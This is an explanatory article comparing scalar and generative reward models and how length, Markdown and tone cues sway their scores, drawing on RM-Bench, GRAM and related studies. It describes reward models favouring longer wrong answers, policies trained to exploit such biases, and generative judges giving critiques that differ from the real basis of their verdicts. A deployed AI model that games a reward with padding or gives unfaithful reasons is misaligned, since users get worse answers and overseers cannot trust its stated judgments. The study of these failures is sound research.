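# Scalar and generative reward models: how well each resists length, formatting and tone cues

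## What are the two kinds of reward model, and what is a surface bias?

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that scores or ranks another language model's answers to a prompt. Developers use reward models because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Unit tests can check a sorting function, but no similar test exists for a letter of condolence or an explanation of inflation. Developers also can't pay people to read every answer produced during training, so they collect a limited number of human judgments and train the reward model on them to evaluate the remaining answers.

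*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes two uses of reward models. In selection, a language model produces several candidate answers, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the top one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores serve as the reward, and training adjusts a language model, called the policy, until its answers score higher. A defect in the reward model affects both uses. If it scores long answers well merely for being long, selection will pick long answers and RLHF will produce a policy that writes them.

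A scalar reward model, the older design, is a language model with a single numerical output. A generative reward model, the newer design, writes either a verdict alone or a critique that ends in one. Developers have hoped that generative models would be harder to sway with length, formatting and tone.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The annotator may be a paid rater, a website visitor or another language model. Most datasets record only the choice, without a grade or a reason.

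To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace it to the ranking of players and sports teams. If r is an answer's score, then

P(chosen beats rejected) = e^r(chosen) / (e^r(chosen) + e^r(rejected)) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

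If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1.0. σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would change the weights more to correct the mistake. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Only the order of the scores matters for picking the best answer, since, as Sun and colleagues stress, any transformation that keeps the order picks the same winner.

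Sun and colleagues show that the formula holds if every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a standard logistic distribution for every pair. Because that distribution is centred on zero, annotators' individual quirks cancel out. If most annotators share a taste, however, the formula includes it in the answer's value.

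The data are also very sparse. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of competing chatbots, Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. An answer in a reward model's training set is typically compared only once, with one other answer. That is too little to estimate its score, so the reward model has to predict the score from features of the text, as it must for answers it has never seen. Length and bullet points are among the easiest of these features to detect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) suggests that scores can shift a good deal when only the surface of an answer changes, partly because even a light rewording produces a new and probably unseen input.

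### What goes in and what comes out

A scalar reward model takes in a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, with no text. The language model turns the input into a list of numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word). One linear layer then converts the list at the last token, called the final hidden state h, into the score r = w·h + b, where w and b are learned. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this design, as does *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) for its conventional models.

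Generative reward models express the score in tokens, and the simplest kind is the verdict-token model. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, show the model a maths problem and a proposed solution, add the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and take the probability of "Yes" as the score. The model gives no reasons. (A token's probability also starts from a linear layer over the last hidden state, so the distance from a scalar model is shorter than it looks.)

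A written-judgment model gets the same input but writes before it scores. In the longer version described in *Generative Verifiers*, the model first works through the solution step by step, and the score is the probability of "Yes" given everything it has written. Because the reasoning can differ between runs, the paper by default samples 32 checks and averages their scores (voting@32). *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the scalar design. Its model writes the principles it will apply, then a critique of each answer, then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each. The paper adds up each answer's scores over several samples, which would not help with a scalar model because it returns the same number every time. The paper also lists a hybrid, "semi-scalar" design that writes a critique and also produces a separate numerical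 score.

Not every language model is a good starting point for a written-judgment model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports failing to build one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and switching to a related model that already reasoned before answering. Comparisons between the two designs therefore often involve different starting models too.

Designs also differ in how many answers they handle at once. Pointwise scoring gives each answer its own score, and scalar models normally work this way. Pairwise scoring reads two answers together and picks one, so a pairwise model cannot easily rate a lone answer. Generative models can do either, and the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues partly combines the two, since it can read several answers together and still write a separate score for each. The order of the answers then becomes a cue unrelated to their text, so Liu, Wang and colleagues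 shuffle them before sampling.

Benchmark tables also list implicit reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model, but the trained policy can still score answers. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is the probability under the trained policy and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually the one training began from. An answer scores high if training made it more likely. Implicit reward models have no scalar head and write no verdict, so they fit neither of the two designs.

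### How form comes to predict the label

A surface cue is a feature of form, such as length, Markdown formatting, a flattering tone or order of presentation, that does not itself make an answer better. A reward model has a surface bias when such cues change its scores.

Length bias is the part of a preference for longer answers that remains when the extra words add nothing. The rest of that preference can be reasonable, because people often like detailed answers for good reasons, and detail takes space. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which aims to remove length bias, notes that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

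Preference labels tend to favour longer answers, lists and jargon, whatever the cause. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often labels favoured the longer of two answers. This was true of 55.7% of the human labels in WebGPT, a set of long-form answers to questions, 59.6% of the labels derived from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and 63.1% of the labels in RLCD, where a language model generated both answers under prompts designed to make one better. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred answers in Chatbot Arena votes averaged 192 words and the others 160. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models train on. When only one answer in a pair used list-style structure, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon,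 the figure was 54.4%.

Large neural networks often fail to find a better rule than length, which is right only 56 times in 100. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues trained a standard scalar model that agreed with 61.5% of held-out labels. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers then followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. The model never became confident on most pairs. Those it did rank confidently were mostly pairs where labelers had preferred the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, labelers had nearly always preferred the shorter one. So the model learns the shortcut from easy examples, which length settles quickly, and makes little progress on the rest.

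A small skew in the preference data can create a surface bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on pairs of answers that differed only in list formatting. The list version won 51% of the time, which is about chance. When they added pairs in which the list version was preferred, amounting to 0.7% of the data, its win rate rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold text raised bold's win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

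Trained reward models can rely on form more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery, vagueness) and asked both people and reward models to choose between versions. Averaged over the five, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. People liked lists too, so some of the apparent bias towards formatting matches human preferences.

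A small example from *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that sets correct answers against subtly wrong ones in different styles, shows the damage in miniature. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, and the scores come from a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong by one word: "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
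| The same wrong answer with an added clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

Getting the physics right raised the score by 0.01, while padding raised it by 0.19. Neither difference is large, but selection depends only on how the scores rank, so a system choosing among these three answers would show the user the long, wrong one. Liu, Yao and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

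### Why writing the check out might help, and why it might not

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the two kinds of model to differ in surface bias. A preference label does not show which quality decided the comparison, so a Bradley–Terry model has to rely on patterns across the whole dataset. If the better answers tend to be detailed and polite, the model learns to reward detail and politeness everywhere, even on questions where only the facts matter. In mathematics, it may score a solution by how thorough it looks, because it cannot work through the problem. A model that writes a critique first has to name the qualities that matter in that particular comparison, which should make it rely less on dataset-wide patterns.

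In an example from *Generative Verifiers*, someone cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to a bundle of two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off the bundle. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and calculates a saving of $42 instead of $34. The solution is fluent and neatly laid out. A classifier with a numerical output gave it 0.999. The written-judgment model redid the step, found the error, and gave an average score of 0.0015 over its sampled checks. The comparison is imperfect because both models learned from solutions marked right or wrong, and neither used the Bradley–Terry loss. The written-judgment model also trained on worked checks that another model had produced with access to a reference solution, while the classifier did not.

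Without that kind of help, a written-judgment model learns from the same labels as a scalar one. Liu, Wang and colleagues reward theirs with +1 when its highest score goes to the answer that the dataset marks as best and with −1 otherwise. If annotators chose the longer answer for its length, a critique that praises its "thoroughness" earns the +1. The training data can be literally the same, since about 52,800 of the 164,000 training pairs that Wang and colleagues use for their generative models come from the Skywork collection in which Bharadwaj and colleagues found the tilt towards lists. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested finished models on pairs that differed only in bold text, the bold version won 95.5% of the time with a scalar model and 99.25% with a generative one. Those two models had different training data, so the figures don't show which design resists the bias better, but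 they do show that a generative model isn't automatically immune to it.

A written reason also may not be the real one. Wang and colleagues compared critiques from several generative models with critiques that people had written for the same pairs, and judged that 20–30% of correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 44%. These figures are imprecise because another language model did the matching, and a critique may differ from the human one and still be sound. One of their examples is clearer. Two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution, and the human critic preferred the first because the second had historical errors. The generative model also preferred the first, but declared both factually correct and gave "better structure" as its reason. Its verdict matched the label, so training on labels alone would have given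 it full reward.

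## Does reading the score from a token instead of a linear head change anything?

A written-judgment model writes reasons and expresses its score in a token, while a scalar model does neither. A verdict-token model expresses its score in a token but writes no reasons, so comparing it with a scalar model nearly isolates the effect of the read-out, the step that turns a language model's internal state into a score.

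### A verdict token is a linear head

The main body of a language model, called the backbone, produces the hidden state h. The unembedding matrix U then turns h into predictions for the next token. U has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of a token's row with h is that token's logit, or raw score:

z_Yes = U_Yes · h and z_No = U_No · h.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

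P(Yes) = e^z_Yes / Σ e^z and P(No) = e^z_No / Σ e^z.

The two denominators are the same, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

P(Yes) / P(No) = e^(z_Yes − z_No).

Taking logarithms gives the log-odds of "Yes" over "No":

log[P(Yes) / P(No)] = z_Yes − z_No = (U_Yes − U_No) · h.

The Yes logit minus the No logit is the scalar model's formula, r = w·h + b, with w = U_Yes − U_No and b = 0. As a toy example, suppose the hidden state is h = (2, 1), with U_Yes = (0.5, 0.3) and U_No = (0.1, −0.1). The logits are 1.3 and 0.1, which differ by 1.2. A linear head with w = (0.4, 0.4) and b = 0 also gives 1.2.

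*Generative Verifiers* uses P(Yes) as its score, which also depends on how much probability goes to words other than "Yes" and "No". Suppose one answer gets 60% "Yes" and 30% "No", and another gets 50% "Yes" and 5% "No". The first has the higher P(Yes), but the second has better odds of "Yes" over "No", at 10 to 1 compared with 2 to 1. Training on "Yes" and "No" labels drives the probability of other words towards zero. P(Yes) is then σ of the log-odds, so P(Yes) and the log-odds rank answers identically.

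The same algebra covers models that compare two answers. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, give a language model an instruction, a user's request and two answers, and train it to reply "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. Let Z_a and Z_b be the logits of the two letters. If we count only those two tokens,

P(A) = e^Z_a / (e^Z_a + e^Z_b) = σ(Z_a − Z_b),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits where the scores used to be. Training the model to say "A" minimises −log σ(Z_a − Z_b), the Bradley–Terry loss.

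### What still differs

A verdict-token model is therefore a linear head that starts from a pretrained direction and comes with a prompt. In practice its input and its loss usually differ from a scalar model's too:

| | Scalar model | "Yes" model | "A or B" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Request and one answer | Request, one answer and a question about it | Instruction, request and both answers |
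| Direction at the start | A newly added layer | U_Yes − U_No | U_A − U_B |
| Usual loss | Bradley–Terry | −log P(Yes) for the chosen answer, −log P(No) for the rejected one | −log P of the right letter |

The starting direction matters most before training. A new linear head gives meaningless scores, whereas a chat model can already answer a yes-or-no question about a solution with some accuracy. The prompt also changes the final hidden state h, because the backbone processes the question after the solution and can include information relevant to the question in h.

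The "Yes" model's loss can be high even when the model ranks the two answers correctly. If the chosen answer has log-odds of 3 and the rejected one has log-odds of 1, the Bradley–Terry loss is only 0.13, because the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The "Yes" model's loss is 1.36, almost all of it from the rejected answer, which the model still rates as good. Training will lower that answer's score even if it was a decent answer that lost the comparison.

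Reading both answers together is the largest change. A scalar model scores each answer without seeing the other, so swapping them exactly reverses the result. In an "A or B" model, Z_a and Z_b both come from one hidden state that has taken in both texts. The model can compare the answers point by point, but nothing in the formula forces it to reverse its verdict when they trade places. (GRAM averages over the two orders to limit this.)

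Developers can also combine a token read-out with a preference loss while scoring each answer separately. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reads one answer and uses the language model's ordinary output layer to get a probability for each of several ratings. Training then raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer beats a rating drawn for the rejected one. If the chosen answer has a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2, and the rejected answer is equally likely to get a 2 or a 1, that probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The continuous version of this scheme becomes the Bradley–Terry model when quality follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The effects of the loss and the token read-out should therefore be judged separately. The paper's benchmark results can't separate them, because its models and the baselines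 started from different language models.

### The same base models with three read-outs

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, come closer to a controlled test. They trained scalar, verdict-token and implicit reward models (which they call explicit, explicit generative and implicit) on the same preference pairs, starting from the same six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. An implicit reward model also gets its score from token probabilities, but it uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, which makes a large difference.

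Their theoretical argument follows a single training step. Let h⁺ be the hidden state of the chosen answer, h⁻ that of the rejected answer and h′ that of some third answer that the model has never seen. To keep the mathematics manageable, Razin and colleagues assume that the hidden states stay fixed and only the final layer learns. One step on a scalar model then changes the third answer's score by approximately

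η · g · (h′·h⁺ − h′·h⁻),

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The words of the answers appear only through their hidden states. Since hidden states encode meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer should gain along with the original, even if it shares none of its words.

Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula for the verdict-token model. When "Yes" and "No" hold all the probability, it amounts to a change in the third answer's log-odds of

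2η · [(1 − p⁺) h′·h⁺ − p⁻ h′·h⁻],

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of "Yes" for the chosen and rejected answers. The inner products are the same as before. Only their weights differ, and the weights come from the loss. If both models used the Bradley–Terry loss, the updates would match up to a factor of 2, which a smaller learning rate would cancel. (When other words hold some probability, the term for the rejected answer can occasionally change sign.)

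In an implicit model, by contrast, raising an answer's score means raising the probability of its particular tokens. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of "sure" lowers that of other tokens, and much of the loss falls on words that would fit equally well, such as "absolutely". The formula for implicit models gives every pair of token positions its own coefficient, which is positive when the two tokens match and can be negative when they differ. Training can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. For a simplified case with one-token answers, the paper proves that an implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens missing from its training data, however long it trains. A scalar model can rank such tokens correctly if its hidden states separate good from bad.

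A small experiment produced the predicted failure in an extreme form. The researchers took statements from a personality dataset and wrote a few replies by hand. The chosen replies agreed with the statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). All the models learned to rank these pairs perfectly. When the test used new wording, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", scalar and verdict-token models still ranked every pair correctly. Implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, far below chance, so training had taught them to prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

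The larger experiment used 2,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers in 200 test pairs with as little word overlap as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. They also tested on maths and code, where the subject itself was new. Accuracy, in per cent, is averaged over the six base models and three training runs each:

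| Test set | Scalar | Verdict-token | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

On reworded answers, reading the score from a token instead of a linear head made almost no difference. Over the three altered versions of the chat data, the scalar models averaged 66.5% and the verdict-token models 66.6%. Both beat the implicit models by about 6 points there but trailed them by about 10 points on maths and code. Razin and colleagues state that their main conclusions about how scalar models compare with implicit models also hold for the verdict-token variant.

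The scalar models did do nearly 4 points better on the original wording. This gap could come from the loss or the prompt, since both differed. With only 200 test pairs, a handful of pairs could also account for much of it.

Training on 1,000 maths pairs instead gave less consistent results. On maths answers from a different benchmark, the scalar models scored 98.8% and the verdict-token models 91.8%. On chat and code, now the unfamiliar subjects, the verdict-token models led by 56.3% to 50.5%. However, their scores for two answers to the same chat or code prompt differed by an average of only 0.25 standard deviations, against 0.76 for the scalar models, and smaller gaps give a policy less to learn from. Because the better type of model changes with the training data and the test, the advantage is hard to attribute to the token itself.

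Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the weakness of implicit models: raising the probability of good answers means learning to write them, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Their implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the scalar model's 98.0%, but could not produce a single valid route. The difficulty of learning to write good answers therefore doesn't explain the gap between implicit and scalar models. Razin and colleagues also tried removing the reference model from the score, and giving the scalar head the hidden states of every token in the answer, but the gap remained in both cases.

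### Where GRAM's gains come from

On RewardBench, a collection of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, Wang, Gan and colleagues report 85.1% for their 8-billion-parameter model, GRAM, and 74.1% for a scalar model trained on the same preference data. GRAM changes much more than replacing the linear head with a letter, so the 11-point gain can't be attributed to that change alone.

GRAM trains in two stages. In the first, the language model learns to write two answers to each prompt, one after the other. The researchers call this pre-training because it needs no preference labels. In the second, the model sees labelled pairs and learns to output "A" or "B" to indicate the better answer. Both stages used 400,000 examples from the Unified-Feedback dataset, with the labels hidden in the first.

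The second stage also uses label smoothing. Instead of training the model to put all its probability on the correct letter, smoothing assigns a small share ε to the wrong one. If "A" is correct, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log P(A) − ε log P(B).

Write d for Z_a − Z_b, so that P(A) = σ(d) and P(B) = σ(−d). Because log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, we can substitute:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε [log σ(d) − d] = −log σ(d) + ε·d.

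The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the gap between the logits. Without the penalty, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the model to be more certain about pairs it already ranks correctly. The penalty moves the lowest loss to σ(d) = 1 − ε, which is 90% confidence because GRAM sets ε to 0.1. This derivation doesn't require a token, so a scalar model could use the same penalty with r(chosen) − r(rejected) in place of d, though GRAM's comparisons don't include one that does.

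The paper's baselines, all trained on the same preference data, make it possible to split up most of the gain. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback (UF) and then on RewardBench (RB):

| Model | UF, 3B | RB, 3B | UF, 8B | RB, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Scalar with an added text-generation loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
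| Verdict-token | 65.3 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| Verdict-token with standard smoothing | 66.2 | 79.0 | 67.9 | 80.7 |
| GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 70.4 | 85.1 |

The separate gains are easiest to see in the 3-billion-parameter results. Moving from the scalar to the verdict-token model adds 6.0 points on RewardBench. GRAM's own form of smoothing, which did better than the standard one, adds another 1.4, bringing the verdict-token model to 80.2%. Pre-training adds the last 3.4 points. In a separate ablation, leaving out pre-training lowered the score by a similar amount, 3.9 points. The smoothing gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose ε = 0.1 after looking at results that included RewardBench.

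Pre-training changes the backbone, not the read-out, so a developer could attach a scalar head afterwards. It seems to help partly by exposing the model to the kind of answers it will judge. When the researchers adapted models to summarisation with 5,000 labelled pairs, accuracy was 74.7% after pre-training on unlabelled summaries, 67.4% after pre-training on general data with the summaries removed, and 56.5% without pre-training.

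That leaves a gap of roughly 6 points between the scalar and verdict-token baselines at both model sizes. The token might explain this gap, but GRAM's verdict-token baseline also receives an instruction and reads both answers at once. Wang, Gan and colleagues attribute its better generalisation to the training task. They think packing two answers and a prompt into one sequence makes the examples noisier and more varied, which discourages overfitting. Their results for scalar models suggest that training choices can also account for several points. At 8 billion parameters, adding a text-generation loss raised the scalar model's accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap with no change to the read-out, though at 3 billion it lowered accuracy.

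On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the order of the two baselines reverses, and the scalar model leads by 2.5 to 3 points. Razin and colleagues' chat experiment showed the same tendency. Scalar models may be better at fitting their training labels, which is only partly an advantage when those labels favour long answers and lists. Neither paper measured whether the extra accuracy came from such cues.

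GRAM's results with policies divide in much the same way. The researchers used several reward models to train a Llama policy and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a baseline system, correcting for the judge's preference for length. The policy won 4.1% of the time when its reward model was the scalar one with the text-generation loss, 5.8% with the plain verdict-token model, 7.9% with smoothing and 11.1% with GRAM. Smoothing and pre-training together account for 5.3 points of the 7-point gap between the scalar model and GRAM. In a selection test, each model picked answers from a set of candidates, and an independently trained reward model judged the picks. The baselines' picks, including those of the verdict-token models, began to get worse once there were more than about 54 candidates. GRAM's did not, so reading the score from a token was not enough on its own to prevent the decline.

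### What the read-out can and cannot explain

Training a scalar head on GRAM's full input (the instruction and both answers) with the same loss would settle the matter, because the head would then differ from GRAM's verdict-token baseline only in the initial value of w. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Wang, Gan and colleagues ran this experiment.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists two 27-billion-parameter baselines from DeepSeek. Both have a linear head, but one scores a single answer and the other reads a pair. The single-answer model scores 81.7% on RewardBench and the pairwise model 87.1%. This 5.4-point gain, close to the one in GRAM, comes without a verdict token. On the other three benchmarks in the table, the pairwise model is about 2 points worse on two and almost level on the third. The table wasn't designed to isolate this change, so it is weak evidence,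 but it fits the view that reading both answers together accounts for most of the gain on RewardBench.

The token's remaining possible advantage is the direction in which w starts. This should matter most when training data are scarce, because a short training run leaves w closer to where it began. Razin and colleagues' proof implies that the advantage fades in the simplified case where hidden states are fixed and a linear head can rank every training pair correctly, because gradient descent then brings the head to the same final direction from any start. Real training stops well before that limit and changes the hidden states, so the starting direction could still have some influence. With only 2,000 training pairs, though, it produced no visible gain on reworded answers.

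None of these experiments deliberately varied length, Markdown or tone. The "superficial cues" that Razin and colleagues study are particular words, and a paraphrase that keeps all the content of a long answer will probably still be long. However, their formula for the scalar model suggests how a length bias could spread. Each training step moves w in the direction h⁺ − h⁻. If chosen answers are usually longer and hidden states encode length, these steps together raise the scores of long answers on every subject. The same inner products that let a model score reworded good answers highly also let a length bias learned from recipes affect its scores for physics answers. These inner products appear in the verdict-token formula too, so replacing the head with a token does not by itself protect against the bias.

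A model can write out its reasons without giving its verdict as a token. Semi-scalar models such as CLoud, another baseline in the same table, write a critique and then produce a numerical score. If models that write before they judge turn out to resist style better on the same training data, the cause is probably the critique rather than the verdict token, because the critique changes the hidden state that either a token or a linear head would use.

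## How is resistance to surface cues measured?

Testing whether a critique makes a model less sensitive to style requires varying style and content separately. Ordinary preference pairs don't do this, because the better answer also tends to be longer and more heavily formatted. RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, separates the two by presenting every answer in three styles.

### How RM-Bench works

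RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 441 in safety, 529 in maths and 228 in code. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues prepared a correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote both, except for the wrong answers to harmful safety prompts, so in most comparisons a reward model can't pick the correct answer just by recognising a stronger writer.

The method for producing wrong answers depended on the domain. For chat, the researchers showed GPT-4o 23 examples of sentences with planted errors (one gave the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two) and had it insert a similar error into a correct answer. Human annotators then checked that the original was right and that the altered version contained the error. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

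In 157 of the safety cases, the prompt only sounds dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong answer is a needless refusal. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful, and the wrong answer is a compliant one from an uncensored Llama model.

GPT-4o normally writes long answers with headings and bold text. Liu and colleagues kept these as the most elaborate version, had GPT-4o strip out the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, and then had it summarise that text to make a concise one. Each prompt ends up with three correct answers and three wrong ones, and the reward model compares every correct answer with every wrong one. The nine comparisons form a 3×3 matrix:

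| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where the styles match, and Hard accuracy is the average of the cells where the wrong answer is more elaborate. If style had no effect on a model's scores, all three figures would be about equal. The simplest summary of how far they differ is the style gap, Easy minus Hard.

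The strength of the length cue in Hard comparisons varies a lot between domains, and it is much stronger in chat than in code. In chat, a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and a wrong answer with Markdown averages 489, about twelve times as many. In code, the averages are 503 and 658. Normal comparisons aren't perfectly balanced for length, because the detailed wrong answers in chat run about 16% longer than the correct answers in the same style.

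RM-Bench also varies only two cues, length and Markdown, and has no test for flattery. Liu and colleagues mention one model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, and they suspect that stock phrases such as "think step by step" could sway others.

### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy, with 89.0% on Easy comparisons, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard score was slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The 46.6% covers Hard comparisons alone, although the paper's abstract calls it an average performance.

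Its results by domain, in per cent, are more extreme than that:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Maths | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |

In safety, one answer refuses and the other complies, a difference so large that style hardly matters. Excluding safety, Hard accuracy averages 31%, meaning that the best reward model of 2024 picked the wrong answer more than two times in three when the error was subtle and the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

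(The chat figures rest on more prompts than the benchmark's statistics suggest. The paper gives 129 chat prompts in one place and 183 in another, and the published chat percentages only work out to whole numbers of comparisons with 183.)

One proposed remedy was to give the model separate outputs for correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large model of this kind, by plotting the two scores against each other. Correct and wrong answers separated clearly only in safety. In maths and code, their correctness scores overlapped heavily, so adding a separate verbosity output had not made the correctness score reliable.

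These results are now mostly of historical interest. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.7% Hard accuracy for a written-judgment model with 32 billion parameters.

### Why Hard accuracy alone misleads

SOLAR-10.7B, an implicit reward model, scored 69.4% on Hard in 2024, almost 23 points above the Skywork model. On Easy, however, it scored only 57.5%. It tends to prefer the plainer answer, which helps when the plain answer is correct and hurts when it is wrong. This is a style bias too, but in the opposite direction from the usual one, and Hard accuracy rewards it. (The RM-Bench table in *RM-R1* lists SOLAR and several other implicit models as generative, so averages over that table's categories don't compare the two designs.)

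A model can also raise its Hard accuracy just by judging content better. If it favors the correct answer more strongly, it will reject the wrong one more often in every style, even if Markdown affects its judgments as much as before.

The style gap deals with the first problem, since SOLAR's gap is −11.9 points, clearly different from zero. But the gap tends to shrink as a model gets better at content, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and opposite biases can cancel in the average. Style moves SteerLM-70B's rankings a good deal in both chat, where its gap is −27.5 points, and maths, where it is +24.0, yet its overall gap is only −6.0 points.

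### Separating content from style

A rough calculation using only these papers' published accuracies can separate the two effects better than either figure can. The calculation does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose that a model's preference for the correct answer, measured in log-odds, is the sum of two parts. The content pull c is the push towards the correct answer when both answers have the same style. The style pull s is the push towards whichever answer is more elaborate. In an Easy comparison the two work together, and in a Hard comparison they oppose each other:

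P(correct, Easy) = σ(c + s), P(correct, Normal) = σ(c), P(correct, Hard) = σ(c − s).

The logit function, logit p = log[p/(1 − p)], undoes σ. This gives logit Easy = c + s and logit Hard = c − s, and therefore

c = (logit Easy + logit Hard)/2 and s = (logit Easy − logit Hard)/2.

For the Skywork model, the logit of 0.890 is 2.09 and the logit of 0.466 is −0.14. The content pull is half their sum, 0.98, and the style pull is half their difference, 1.11. Hard accuracy falls below 50% when the style pull is larger than the content pull, as it is here.

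Normal accuracy isn't used to find c and s, so it can be used to check the formula, which predicts that normal accuracy equals σ(c). The first four models below come from the results already described or from those of Chen and colleagues. The last two are scalar models tested by Liu and colleagues, both built on the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Content pull | Style pull | Normal, predicted | Normal, reported |
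|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | 79.2 | 59.7 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 70.4 | 71.7 |
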